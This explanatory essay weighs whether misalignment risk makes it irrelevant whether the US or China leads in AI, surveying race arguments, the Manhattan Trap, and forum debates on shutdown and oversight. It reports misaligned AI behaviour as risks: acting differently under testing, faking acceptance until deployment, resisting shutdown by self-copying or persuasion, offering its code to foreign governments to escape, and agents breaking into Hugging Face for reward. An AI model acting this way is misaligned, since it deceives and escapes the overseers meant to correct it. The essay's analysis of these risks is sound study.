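# Whether Misalignment Risk Makes It Irrelevant Whether the United States or China Leads in AI

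## The question, its terms and where the argument comes from

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how much it matters which country first builds AI far more capable than people. The debate is mostly about the United States and China, since few other states have the data centres, chips and companies needed to build it. American developers are currently ahead, and even *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay about a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), assumes this.

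In its simplest form, the argument for racing is that the United States must reach superintelligence before China because whoever has it will be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and a democracy would do less harm with that power than a dictatorship. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* states that the more important one expects AI to be, the more important it is that the free world get it first. The reply is that if a superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it does not do what its makers want, Americans gain nothing from having built it first.

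People who think it matters which country leads imagine a superintelligence that follows orders, so the outcome depends on who gives them, while people who think misalignment makes the lead irrelevant imagine one that obeys no one. Nobody knows yet which kind the first superintelligence would be, and much of the dispute is about how much weight to give each possibility and the cases in between.

### Terms

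Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Nobody has announced a system that all sides accept as superintelligent. Most writers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come first, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI systems would take over the work of improving AI. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimates have since moved to earlier dates.

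Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its builders or users intend, rather than goals of its own. Misalignment means that it pursues goals its builders did not intend. For example, if a shop owner tells a program to reduce customer complaints to zero, the program might remove the complaints form from the website. Complaints would fall to zero, but customers would be as unhappy as before. This would happen because the owner gave the program the wrong goal, not because the program was malicious.

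Rendall and colleagues compare this kind of failure to the sorcerer's apprentice, and they add a second kind that careful wording would not prevent. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A developer who sees the right behaviour in training therefore cannot tell which goal produced it, and the difference may show only after the system is deployed. Testing helps less than one would hope, because frontier systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

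Loss of control means that no human group can correct, restrain or shut down the most powerful AI systems. Misalignment alone is not loss of control, because the shop owner can still switch the program off. People might not be able to switch off a superintelligence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to prevent people from correcting it. It could do great harm without being hostile, for example by using up things that people need. How likely this is remains contested. In the survey just mentioned, 40 percent of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043.

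Partial alignment is any outcome between full human control and total loss of control in which the controller's wishes or values still have some effect. The controller is the government, company or group whose instructions or values an AI system follows, so far as it follows any. For example, an AI would be partially aligned if it ignored its government's daily orders but kept to the values its builders had trained into it.

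The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and means technological superiority great enough for "complete world domination". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that for a military advantage to be decisive, the new capability would have to arrive in a rapid leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains, and would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Mateusz, who quotes Bostrom's definition in a May 2025 piece on AI arms races for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that being much stronger is enough, citing Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political result it wanted.

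Here, the leader is the country whose developers first build AI powerful enough to decide the outcome. Having the best products this year is only evidence of which country that will be. The lead is how far ahead of the runner-up the leader is in time, and it may be what policy can change. In a 2025 forum discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant pointed out that people hardly ever get to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. The usual choice is closer to whether Chinese AGI arrives six to twelve months after American AGI or three to six months after it.

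Racing means giving up safety for speed in order to be first. A country can try to stay ahead without racing in this sense, for instance by guarding its research against theft.

### Three claims under one slogan

People who argue that misalignment makes the leader's identity unimportant may mean any of the following:

- (a) The leader's identity makes no difference at all.
- (b) It makes less difference than the size of the misalignment risk.
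- (c) It gives no good reason to race, once the costs and dangers of racing are counted in.

Claim (a) is the boldest, and people tend to attach a condition to it. During a long defence of American ideals, a participant in the same forum discussion conceded in brackets that if alignment turns out not to be possible, "it doesn't matter which country builds" the machine that kills everyone. The claim depends mostly on that condition. Claim (b) is a comparison, and a person can hold it while thinking a Chinese-led future would be much worse than an American-led one. Claim (c) concerns what a government should do.

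Each can be true while the others are false. Suppose, with placeholder numbers, that a future under the preferred leader is worth 100, a future under the other country is worth 80, and loss of control is worth 0, with a 30 percent chance of losing control whoever leads. Which country leads then makes a difference of 14 points (70 percent of the gap of 20), while the misalignment risk takes 30 points off the preferred leader's future. So (b) is true and (a) is false. If racing would raise the preferred country's chance of leading from 50 to 90 percent without increasing the risk of losing control, it would add 5.6 points (40 percent of 14). That would be a good reason to race, so (c) would also be false.

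If the other country's future is instead worth only 10 points and the chance of losing control is 5 percent, the leader's identity counts for 85.5 points and the misalignment risk for 5, so (a) and (b) are both false. Now suppose racing has the same effect on who leads but also brings a 50 percent chance of a war that leaves nothing of value. The expected result falls from about 52 points without racing to about 43 with it, so (c) is true even though (a) and (b) are false.

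Katzke and Futerman hold a similar view. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States keeps its liberal and democratic character. They decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, but they still oppose a race because it could start a war between great powers, make loss of control more likely, and give a few Americans enough power to end democracy at home. Mateusz similarly distinguishes the claim that American dominance would be good, other things equal, from the claim that racing is the best bet for getting American values to prevail. The United States could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than it would have been without the race.

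A case in which only (a) is true has to be more contrived. For example, AI might be certain to stay under control, and both countries might be certain to use it equally well for the world as a whole. Which country leads would then make no difference to humanity, so (a) would be true. Claim (b) would be false, because the difference can't be smaller than a misalignment risk of zero. Claim (c) could also be false, because a government does not have to take humanity's standpoint and may have good reasons of its own to want to be in charge. But if all the claims are judged from humanity's standpoint, (c) follows directly from (a).

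Taking a national standpoint can change the decision, however. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it, which leaves a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and that this would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad would go ahead because 10 percent is the lower risk, even though it is a risk to everyone alive. Katzke and Futerman do not recommend this and propose verification instead. If Washington and Beijing can each be confident that the other is not building a superintelligence, the reason to go first largely disappears.

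### How the argument developed

Most parts of the argument existed by 2014. Bostrom compared humanity's position under a superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on collaboration, he expected that if several projects were close to building advanced AI and the first stood to gain a great deal, all of them might sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning. His remedy was to collaborate early, while nobody yet knew who would benefit most from it, and to adopt a "common good principle" of developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

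The summary also contains two early doubts about the model. First, a team that spends nothing on safety would gain nothing of value by winning, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of a better outcome. A race might therefore produce less safety than everyone wants without reducing it to zero. Second, in comments included in the summary, Miles Brundage questioned whether there is really a trade-off between safety and capability, since customers may reward companies whose products are safe. The competitors in the summary are projects, and the United States and China became the main competitors only in later versions of the argument.

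Mateusz dates that shift to 2024. American officials and executives had spoken of an AI race with China before then. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American industry and let China move faster. But it was often unclear whether people who spoke of a race meant a contest for world domination or ordinary economic competition. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, removed the ambiguity with *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years and overwhelm even a nuclear-armed opponent. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He also argued that a dictator with the same advantage could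 make his rule permanent, since robotic soldiers and police would never join a coup or a popular revolt.

Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in democracy because he did not know what the right values were and wanted institutions that could correct their mistakes, so his case did not depend on American values being the correct ones. He also argued that a comfortable American lead would give time to deal with misalignment. His essay is therefore harder to rebut than the slogan about nationality suggests. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies seek military superiority through AI and share the benefits with countries that joined it. A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

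Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied the same October with *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that the race to build AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He based this on a forecast that people will probably build AGI before anyone works out how to control it. Whether someone ends up near claim (a) depends largely on whether they share that forecast. Tegmark's alternative was to build only "tool AI", systems that people know how to control, under national safety standards. When the commission's report appeared, Tegmark (2024) repeated his argument in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control is a greater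 danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

The 2025 forum discussion approached the question from the opposite direction. The person who started it accepted that AGI would serve a great power's national interest and asked why anyone should assume that an American AGI would be better. Several people answered by comparing the two governments. One replied that the first question was whether a country's AI companies were likely to produce an aligned superintelligence at all, and thought Chinese companies had given alignment less attention. If that is right, (a) is false even for somebody with no preference between the two governments.

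By September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a few weeks after investigators had reported on how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues quote the slogan and reply that a race carries three dangers: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of the result. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of the international order, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead. They are arguing for (c), because they count an American defeat among the dangers, which would make little sense if it made no difference who led.

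## The case that the leader's identity does not matter

The view that it makes no difference who leads can fit into one sentence. *Beating China to ASI* (2025), an essay about who would benefit if the United States reached superintelligence before China, mentions the possibility that AI kills everyone whichever country develops it, and then turns to other questions. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

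1. A superintelligence built with present methods would probably be misaligned.
2. The methods would fail in the same way in the United States and in China.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would take power from the people who built it as well as from everyone else.
4. So the outcome would be the same whoever built it.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the premises support. If a superintelligence would probably, but not certainly, be misaligned, the leader's identity could still matter in the cases where alignment works. Someone who claims that the leader makes no difference at all must therefore consider those cases too unlikely to count.

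### Why present methods would fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bleakest version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding of AI, humanity will go extinct.

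Their main reason, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, is that they think the big AI companies do not understand the software they are making and work in a way closer to alchemy than to science. An alchemist could see what a mixture did but had no theory to predict what a new one would do. A developer who trains a system more capable than any before it is in a similar position, and if the system is a superintelligence, the developer may have no chance to correct a mistake.

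In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will need a design quite different from today's language models. A long delay would therefore not refute them, but better methods might, since their forecast is about methods like the present ones. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, which leaves room for a different outcome.

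A reviewer for Lawfare thought the book's thesis was unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If weaker systems fail in alarming ways before then, developers may learn from the failures, or governments may step in.

Tegmark bases a similar forecast on the state of alignment research. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argued against the "entente", Amodei and the RAND Corporation's name for a proposed coalition of democracies. He objected that most of what companies call alignment trains a language model not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, tools and other programs, and he thought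 research on aligning such combinations was too primitive in 2024 to count as a field.

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for keeping AI under control. He said he would not believe a company that claimed to have a plan but kept it from competitors, because a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner's AI were under control.

Some of his evidence was weak. He cited research on AI systems that deceive people, but one reader replied that only two of its examples supported his claim. In two others, the developers had not tried to prevent deception, and the GPT-4 examples came from tests of what the model could do, not what it tends to do. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues cited a stronger example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, as a case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of a reward. The incident is good evidence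 that present training can leave a system with aims its developers did not intend, but researchers can still only infer how a superintelligence would behave.

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) argues that current training methods might stop working once AI systems are smarter than the people who train them. Human reviewers now look at thousands of a system's answers and reward the ones they like, which works tolerably well while the reviewers are smarter than the system. But an AI that could do ten years of military research in a few months would be smarter than its reviewers, and it might pretend to accept their guidance until they deployed it. The paper compares this to raising children. Taking away toys works on a small child, who lies badly, but a teenager will say what the parents want to hear and then sneak out of the house.

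The same piece also includes the concern that an AI might mistake North Korea for Italy, which is a different problem from misalignment. A system could get every fact right and still pursue goals of its own, so fewer such errors would be little evidence of alignment.

### Why both countries' builders would lose

The premise that the methods would fail in the same way in both countries gets the least argument. Yudkowsky and Soares express it with the word "anyone" in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reasons concern how developers train AI, and American and Chinese developers using the same training methods would be equally unable to tell what goals the training had produced.

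The policies they favour make no exception for either country. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for governments that want to prevent anyone from building it. People who trusted one country to build superintelligence safely would have less reason to ask for a treaty that binds every country.

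Tegmark reasons that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. Even if he is right, one side could cut more corners than the other. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to win such a race now, though they think American talk of a race could push it into one.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win any conflict with humanity easily. *The Problem*, an essay that makes a similar case, argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because it has no limit like the one the birth canal places on the size of the human brain. If this is right, a government that built a superintelligence would lose power along with everyone else, since its army would be as easy to defeat as any other.

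Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. They do not think switching it off would work reliably, because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They also repeat researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the AI could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world. Rivalry between countries would then help the AI escape.

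The Center for AI Policy argues that a misaligned AI could harm the government that uses it. If told to hack enemy servers, the AI might hack the government's own servers because that is the easiest way to take control of its reward. If asked for power plants, it might take most of the electricity for itself, and if asked for biological weapons, it might release them at home. The Center compares such a system to a missile that explodes on its launch pad, and concludes that it "won't matter" if China is first to a misaligned AI this powerful.

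The missile comparison suggests a milder danger than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because an exploding missile mostly hurts people near the launch pad. If a misaligned Chinese superintelligence mostly hurt China, the United States could let China go first and suffer the accident. If it would kill everyone, the United States has as much reason to stop a Chinese project as to stop its own. So even if it does not matter which country builds a misaligned superintelligence, it can matter enormously whether any country does. An article in Persuasion calling for a moratorium likewise argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces.

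### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and ask what else those people have to believe. Their argument does not rely on a forecast that alignment will fail.

The argument begins with how bad losing control would be. If a superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it could also defeat those of the country that built it. Anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would be so powerful must therefore accept that losing control of it would threaten that country's existence. If it would not be so powerful, coming second would be much less of a disaster, and there would be less reason to race.

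The blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* had made a similar point earlier, arguing that people are inconsistent about AI. If AI is like electricity or cars, a country that falls behind can steal the technology and catch up, but if a country must get it first, then alignment is worth worrying about. The post did not conclude that the leader's identity is irrelevant, and still counted on "the good guys" as the second-best option if it was impossible for everyone to cooperate.

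Katzke and Futerman next consider how likely loss of control would be. A state's advantage would be decisive only if it held against its rivals' AI systems as well as their armies, and against any coalition those rivals might form. Gradual gains probably would not achieve this, so people who expect a decisive advantage should also expect very rapid progress.

Rapid progress makes AI harder to control because a method that works on one system may fail on another that is many times more capable, and developers would have little time to find a new one. A system useful in war would probably also need to pursue goals and act without waiting for human approval. A race adds to the danger by giving governments a reason to move money and people from control research to making AI more capable.

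The argument about how bad loss of control would be is hard to reject because it relies on the same assumption about power that motivates the race. The argument about likelihood is weaker. It shows that loss of control is more likely with rapid progress than with slow progress, but not whether the chance rises from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 30 percent to 80 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the probability is "high", which goes further than their reasoning supports and is hard to reconcile with their decision to take no position on it.

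They also describe two dangers that would remain if control were certain. One is war, since China or Russia might attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win. They find each of these unpromising:

- If the rivals did not understand the stakes, they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
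- Secrecy would be hard to keep, because a project of this size needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- If the rivals thought they could win, the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

The other danger is a coup at home. The few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over its rivals.

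Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but would race if the other raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their payoff table, if read to match their description, gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is greater than one in nine, and inspections might well provide that much confidence.

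The result depends on the 2 being lower than the 10. If a government valued winning alone at 12, the table would become a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections would no longer be enough. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on the risks being large enough to spoil a victory. Katzke and Futerman think a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or upheaval at home is enough, but a government confident of controlling both its AI and its own officials might disagree.

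Katzke and Futerman do not ask governments to put humanity ahead of the nation. They mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere and said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. They call his position extreme and say their argument does not need it. Someone who agrees with Compton can think it matters a great deal who wins and still consider the risk of extinction more important.

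### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the third danger of a race, after defeat and war. They expect competition to speed up the automation of weapons, and perhaps of decisions to launch nuclear missiles. Because nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, two governments could also go to war each thinking it was stronger.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would attack to stop a rival's project. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

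A race to develop AGI favours whoever worries least about losing control of it, because development is quicker and easier without attention to safety. The race also leaves less time for alignment research and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Even developers who want to be careful will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Researchers use game-theoretic models of races to estimate how much racing adds to the risk in practice.

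Rendall and colleagues make the precautionary argument that even a modest chance of losing everything makes a race a bad idea. They do not say that disaster is likely. They write that none of their scenarios is "a foregone conclusion", and they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Because their argument needs only a modest chance of disaster, it is easier to accept than the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but for the same reason it can't show that the leader's identity is irrelevant.

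If an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm everyone, no state gains when its rival loses control of one, so even enemies have a reason to share what they learn about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If countries shared solutions to alignment in this way, whichever country built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it, and the leader's identity would matter less.

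### What each argument supports

These authors all oppose a careless race, so they often appear on the same side of the debate, but only some of them give reasons to think that the leader's identity makes no difference. The table sorts them by which claim they support: that the leader's identity makes no difference (a), that it makes less difference than the misalignment risk (b), or that it gives no good reason to race (c).

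| Authors | What their argument supports |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | (a), (b) and (c), for any superintelligence built with methods like today's |
| Tegmark | (a) and (b) while nobody knows how to control AGI, and (c) |
| Center for AI Policy | (a) for misaligned AI only; the leader matters again once alignment works |
| Katzke and Futerman | (c) only |
| Rendall and colleagues | (c) only |

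The Center for AI Policy comes closest to saying that the leader is irrelevant, but it does so in a piece about how America can win. It wants strong safety precautions and mandatory outside evaluations so that American companies can learn to align their systems and the "free world" can rely on them. This suggests that the winner's nationality would still matter once alignment was solved.

Tegmark's view is also conditional. He would allow AGI if its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. Regulators already require this for nuclear reactors, and he puts the accepted risk of a meltdown below 0.0001 percent a year. With such a guarantee, the race would no longer be what he calls suicidal. He would still have a reason to oppose it, because he expects both countries to gain far more from AI they can control than either would gain by dominating the other. That reason supports (c), but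 it would not show that a world under one country's control would be as good as a world under the other's.

In a later post, Tegmark describes a group within AI safety who think that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own side should therefore build it. They can accept that a misaligned system would be a disaster for everyone and still disagree with him, as long as they have some hope that their own side would be more likely to avoid that disaster.

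The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that the risk is high and the same for both countries. If the risk is the same but low, either country would probably keep control of its AI, and people would live with whatever the winner did with its power. If the risk is high but differs between the countries, even someone with no preference between the two governments has a strong reason to want the safer country to lead. For example, if one country had a 70 percent chance of losing control and the other a 90 percent chance, humanity would be three times as likely to keep control under the first.

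If failure is almost certain for anyone who tries, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the risk can differ only slightly between countries. Even a slight difference would matter, since a 95 percent risk leaves five times the chance of survival that a 99 percent risk does. The leader's identity would make no difference at all only if the risks were equal, as they would be if alignment were impossible for both countries.

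People with lower estimates need separate evidence that the two countries are equally likely to fail, and neither Tegmark nor the Center for AI Policy provides any. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. On those figures, AI would probably stay under human control, and who controlled it would matter a great deal. *Situational Awareness* argues that every month of lead also matters for safety, so Aschenbrenner does not accept that the risk is the same whichever country leads.

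## The case that the leader changes the odds of losing control

The argument is that the risk of losing control depends on what people do as well as on the technology. Developers can work hard on alignment or neglect it, and they can notice that a system is going wrong or miss the signs. Whoever has authority over them can order them to stop or let them carry on. If the United States and China differ in any of these ways, which country leads can change the odds of losing control. The premise that both countries run the same risk is easiest to accept if misalignment is a fixed property of the technology, as radioactivity is of uranium.

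A rough calculation shows how effort, warning and willingness to stop combine. Suppose that people lose control whenever a powerful system is misaligned and nobody halts it, and that a halt always works if somebody orders one. Then:

risk = chance of misalignment × (1 − chance that someone in authority learns of it × chance that they then order a halt)

All the numbers in this table are placeholders.

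| | Misaligned | Authorities learn of it | They order a halt | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| China | 70% | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| China with better warning | 70% | 60% | 80% | 36% |

In the second row, China is twice as likely as the United States to act on a warning but still runs the higher risk, because its leaders hear about fewer problems. With better warning, China becomes the safer leader. Even a government certain to halt a dangerous project can't do so if it never learns of the danger. The formula also understates the risk for both countries, because a sufficiently capable AI might prevent people from halting it unless the warning comes early enough.

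### The argument for an American lead

In April 2025, Tomás B. started a discussion on the online forum LessWrong titled *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* In the discussion, Jackson Wagner asked whether a country's companies could produce an aligned superintelligence at all. He thought China had far fewer people working on AI safety, and guessed that more of their work was about stopping chatbots from making things up or saying something politically incorrect. Such work might do nothing about an AI that hides its goals.

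Wagner made much of his case by asking questions. He asked whether China had counterparts to the American and British government institutes for AI safety, and whether any Chinese company had published a plan for handling dangerous models as detailed as those of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. He also asked which prominent Chinese scientists had spoken publicly about the risk of extinction, and whether anyone had resigned from a Chinese AI company in protest. These are factual questions whose answers can change. Another participant, Mitchell Porter, replied with a 2024 summary by the organisation Concordia AI, which had counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. Porter concluded that the discussion existed in China but was much less prominent than in the United States.

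Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance, reached a similar view in *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 October 2025. He expected the leading project to put less effort into preventing an AI takeover if China led. But he attributed part of this gap to the West's general lead in AI research rather than to a deep cultural difference. This weakens his argument somewhat, because China's safety research might well grow as it overtook the United States in AI. Today's gap may therefore be a poor guide to a world in which China leads.

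For the leader to matter, extra effort on safety must also reduce the risk. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, where "x risk" means existential risk, one user broke the argument into three assumptions: that developers can control a superintelligence built with current methods, that doing so takes significant extra money or time, and that American companies are much more likely to spend it. The user found the last assumption reasonable but thought the first was probably false. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He thought developers might have a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover if they spent about 5 percent more than short-term commercial interest would justify, though he still put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 50 percent.

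The argument from effort is strongest if making AI safe takes an amount of effort that a careful company would make and a careless one would not. If it took no effort, every developer would presumably do it, and if no amount of effort were enough, the developer's nationality would not help. If the argument is right, Chinese developers with models as capable as the best American ones would devote a smaller share of their staff and computing power to alignment, and more of their models' dangerous behaviors would be discovered only after release. This prediction could be wrong even if China had few alignment researchers of its own, because Chinese companies can use methods that American researchers publish.

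Erich Grunewald argued from openness in the same April discussion. He expected censorship and state control of the media in China to hide bad decisions, recklessness and "warning shots" (failures that do limited harm but reveal a larger danger). He cited the Party's suppression of information about COVID's origins. He admitted that the United States had kept the Manhattan Project secret, but said that was a long time ago. A participant called ProgramCrafter objected that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are, and was willing to say only that the two countries were equally opaque.

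That is a fair point about what companies choose to publish. But Grunewald's argument also covers what they would rather hide, which employees who resign can describe to reporters if the press is free to print it. The Human Rights Foundation, or HRF (2026), says the Chinese state has silenced journalists, labour advocates and human rights lawyers who challenge harms from AI. HRF warns against taking the absence of visible opposition as public agreement.

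The idea that AI might escape control does reach Chinese readers, however. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a Chinese translation of an essay by Dario Amodei that omitted only the paragraph calling the Party a threat. Such cuts are most likely self-censorship. An engineer in China can therefore read about loss of control in general, but it would be harder to say publicly that a Party-backed project is about to cause it. One participant in the October discussion was "not betting on Chinese Yudkowsky" if the Party had decided to go all in on AI.

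If Grunewald is right, the public should learn of a larger share of serious failures at American companies than at Chinese ones, and learn of them sooner. This is hard to test, because a country that hides its failures looks the same from outside as a country that has none. As a partial test, outsiders can look for dangerous behaviour in models that anyone can download, such as some of DeepSeek's, and then check whether the developer had already disclosed it. Public statements by Chinese scientists are less useful because, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out, people who understand the system generally avoid contradicting the Party, and some prominent figures may be repeating an official message.

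Grunewald also argued that more groups can check the government in the United States than in China, including voters, courts, the press and nonprofit organisations. They might improve regulation, push a government AI project towards responsible decisions, or stop somebody from using an early AGI to seize power. If these checks matter for loss of control, there should be cases in which a court, a legislature or public pressure forces an American AI project to take a precaution that its leaders did not want. But checks can also delay a halt. A company could challenge a shutdown order in court, and Congress could spend months arguing about whether the danger was real.

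One participant in the October discussion suggested that AI safety advocates may favour an American lead because they feel they have more influence on the heads of American companies and might persuade them to pause. The participant thought advocates based in the United States were almost certainly right about this, but also listed a less flattering explanation, that they only imagine their influence. If the influence is real, companies should give something up because of it. A published safety policy is weak evidence of influence if it never makes the company lose a customer or accept a week's delay. A postponed product would be better evidence, provided the company had no commercial reason to postpone it.

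These arguments are easily confused with an argument about the length of the lead. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a country that far ahead would have time to slow down if it chose to. Delaney expects any Chinese lead to be narrow, since China would have had to catch up first, and fears that both countries would then race recklessly. But that danger comes from the narrow gap, so a narrow American lead would create it too. One participant in the October discussion attributed about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI takeover and the rest to a worse future if people kept control, but noted that part of the extra risk might come from the close race that a Chinese win implies. Finding out whether the risk depends on which country leads would require comparing American and Chinese leads of the same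 length.

### The argument for a Chinese lead

The October discussion began with a user called faul_sname, who thought a government would at some point have to shut down or take over AI projects that were both profitable and popular. The user could not say that the United States was more likely than China to "hit the big red button".

The best-known argument that China would be less likely to lose control of AI comes from Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in May 2025 in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih thinks the Party puts keeping power above almost everything else, and would accept deaths or years of slower growth to avoid giving up control of the banks or letting scientists become more independent. He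 does not credit it with unusual concern for humanity, but he thinks it is very afraid that somebody, in China or abroad, will use AI to undermine its authority.

Shih found evidence of this in a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group. As Shih summarised it, Ding wanted China to invest in AI but not go all out until it knew where the brakes were. Ding also runs the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission, which was handling AI at the time. Shih expected the main change to come at lower levels, where the Party would appoint people in government agencies and companies who could stop an AI system if necessary. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek already had such a person or team, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

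In June 2026 a LessWrong writer took the argument further and suggested that the worse one thinks the Party's motives are, the more one can trust it to guard against a rogue superintelligence. A regime preoccupied with power, the writer argued, would see a data centre full of AI geniuses as the beginning of an invasion. The writer contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the American government steps in only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about misalignment. The writer did not end up supporting a Chinese lead, but no longer thought it would be much worse than an American one.

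According to a second-hand report, at least one senior Chinese leader is also worried about AI itself. Commenting on Delaney's essay, Joseph Chu wrote that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had met a Politburo member who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously, and that Hinton thought China was more likely than the United States to act on it. Delaney had not seen the interview in which Hinton described this, and he still thought AI safety was more prominent in the West. Both views could be right, because a large research community helps with aligning an AI, but a few worried leaders may be enough to order a halt.

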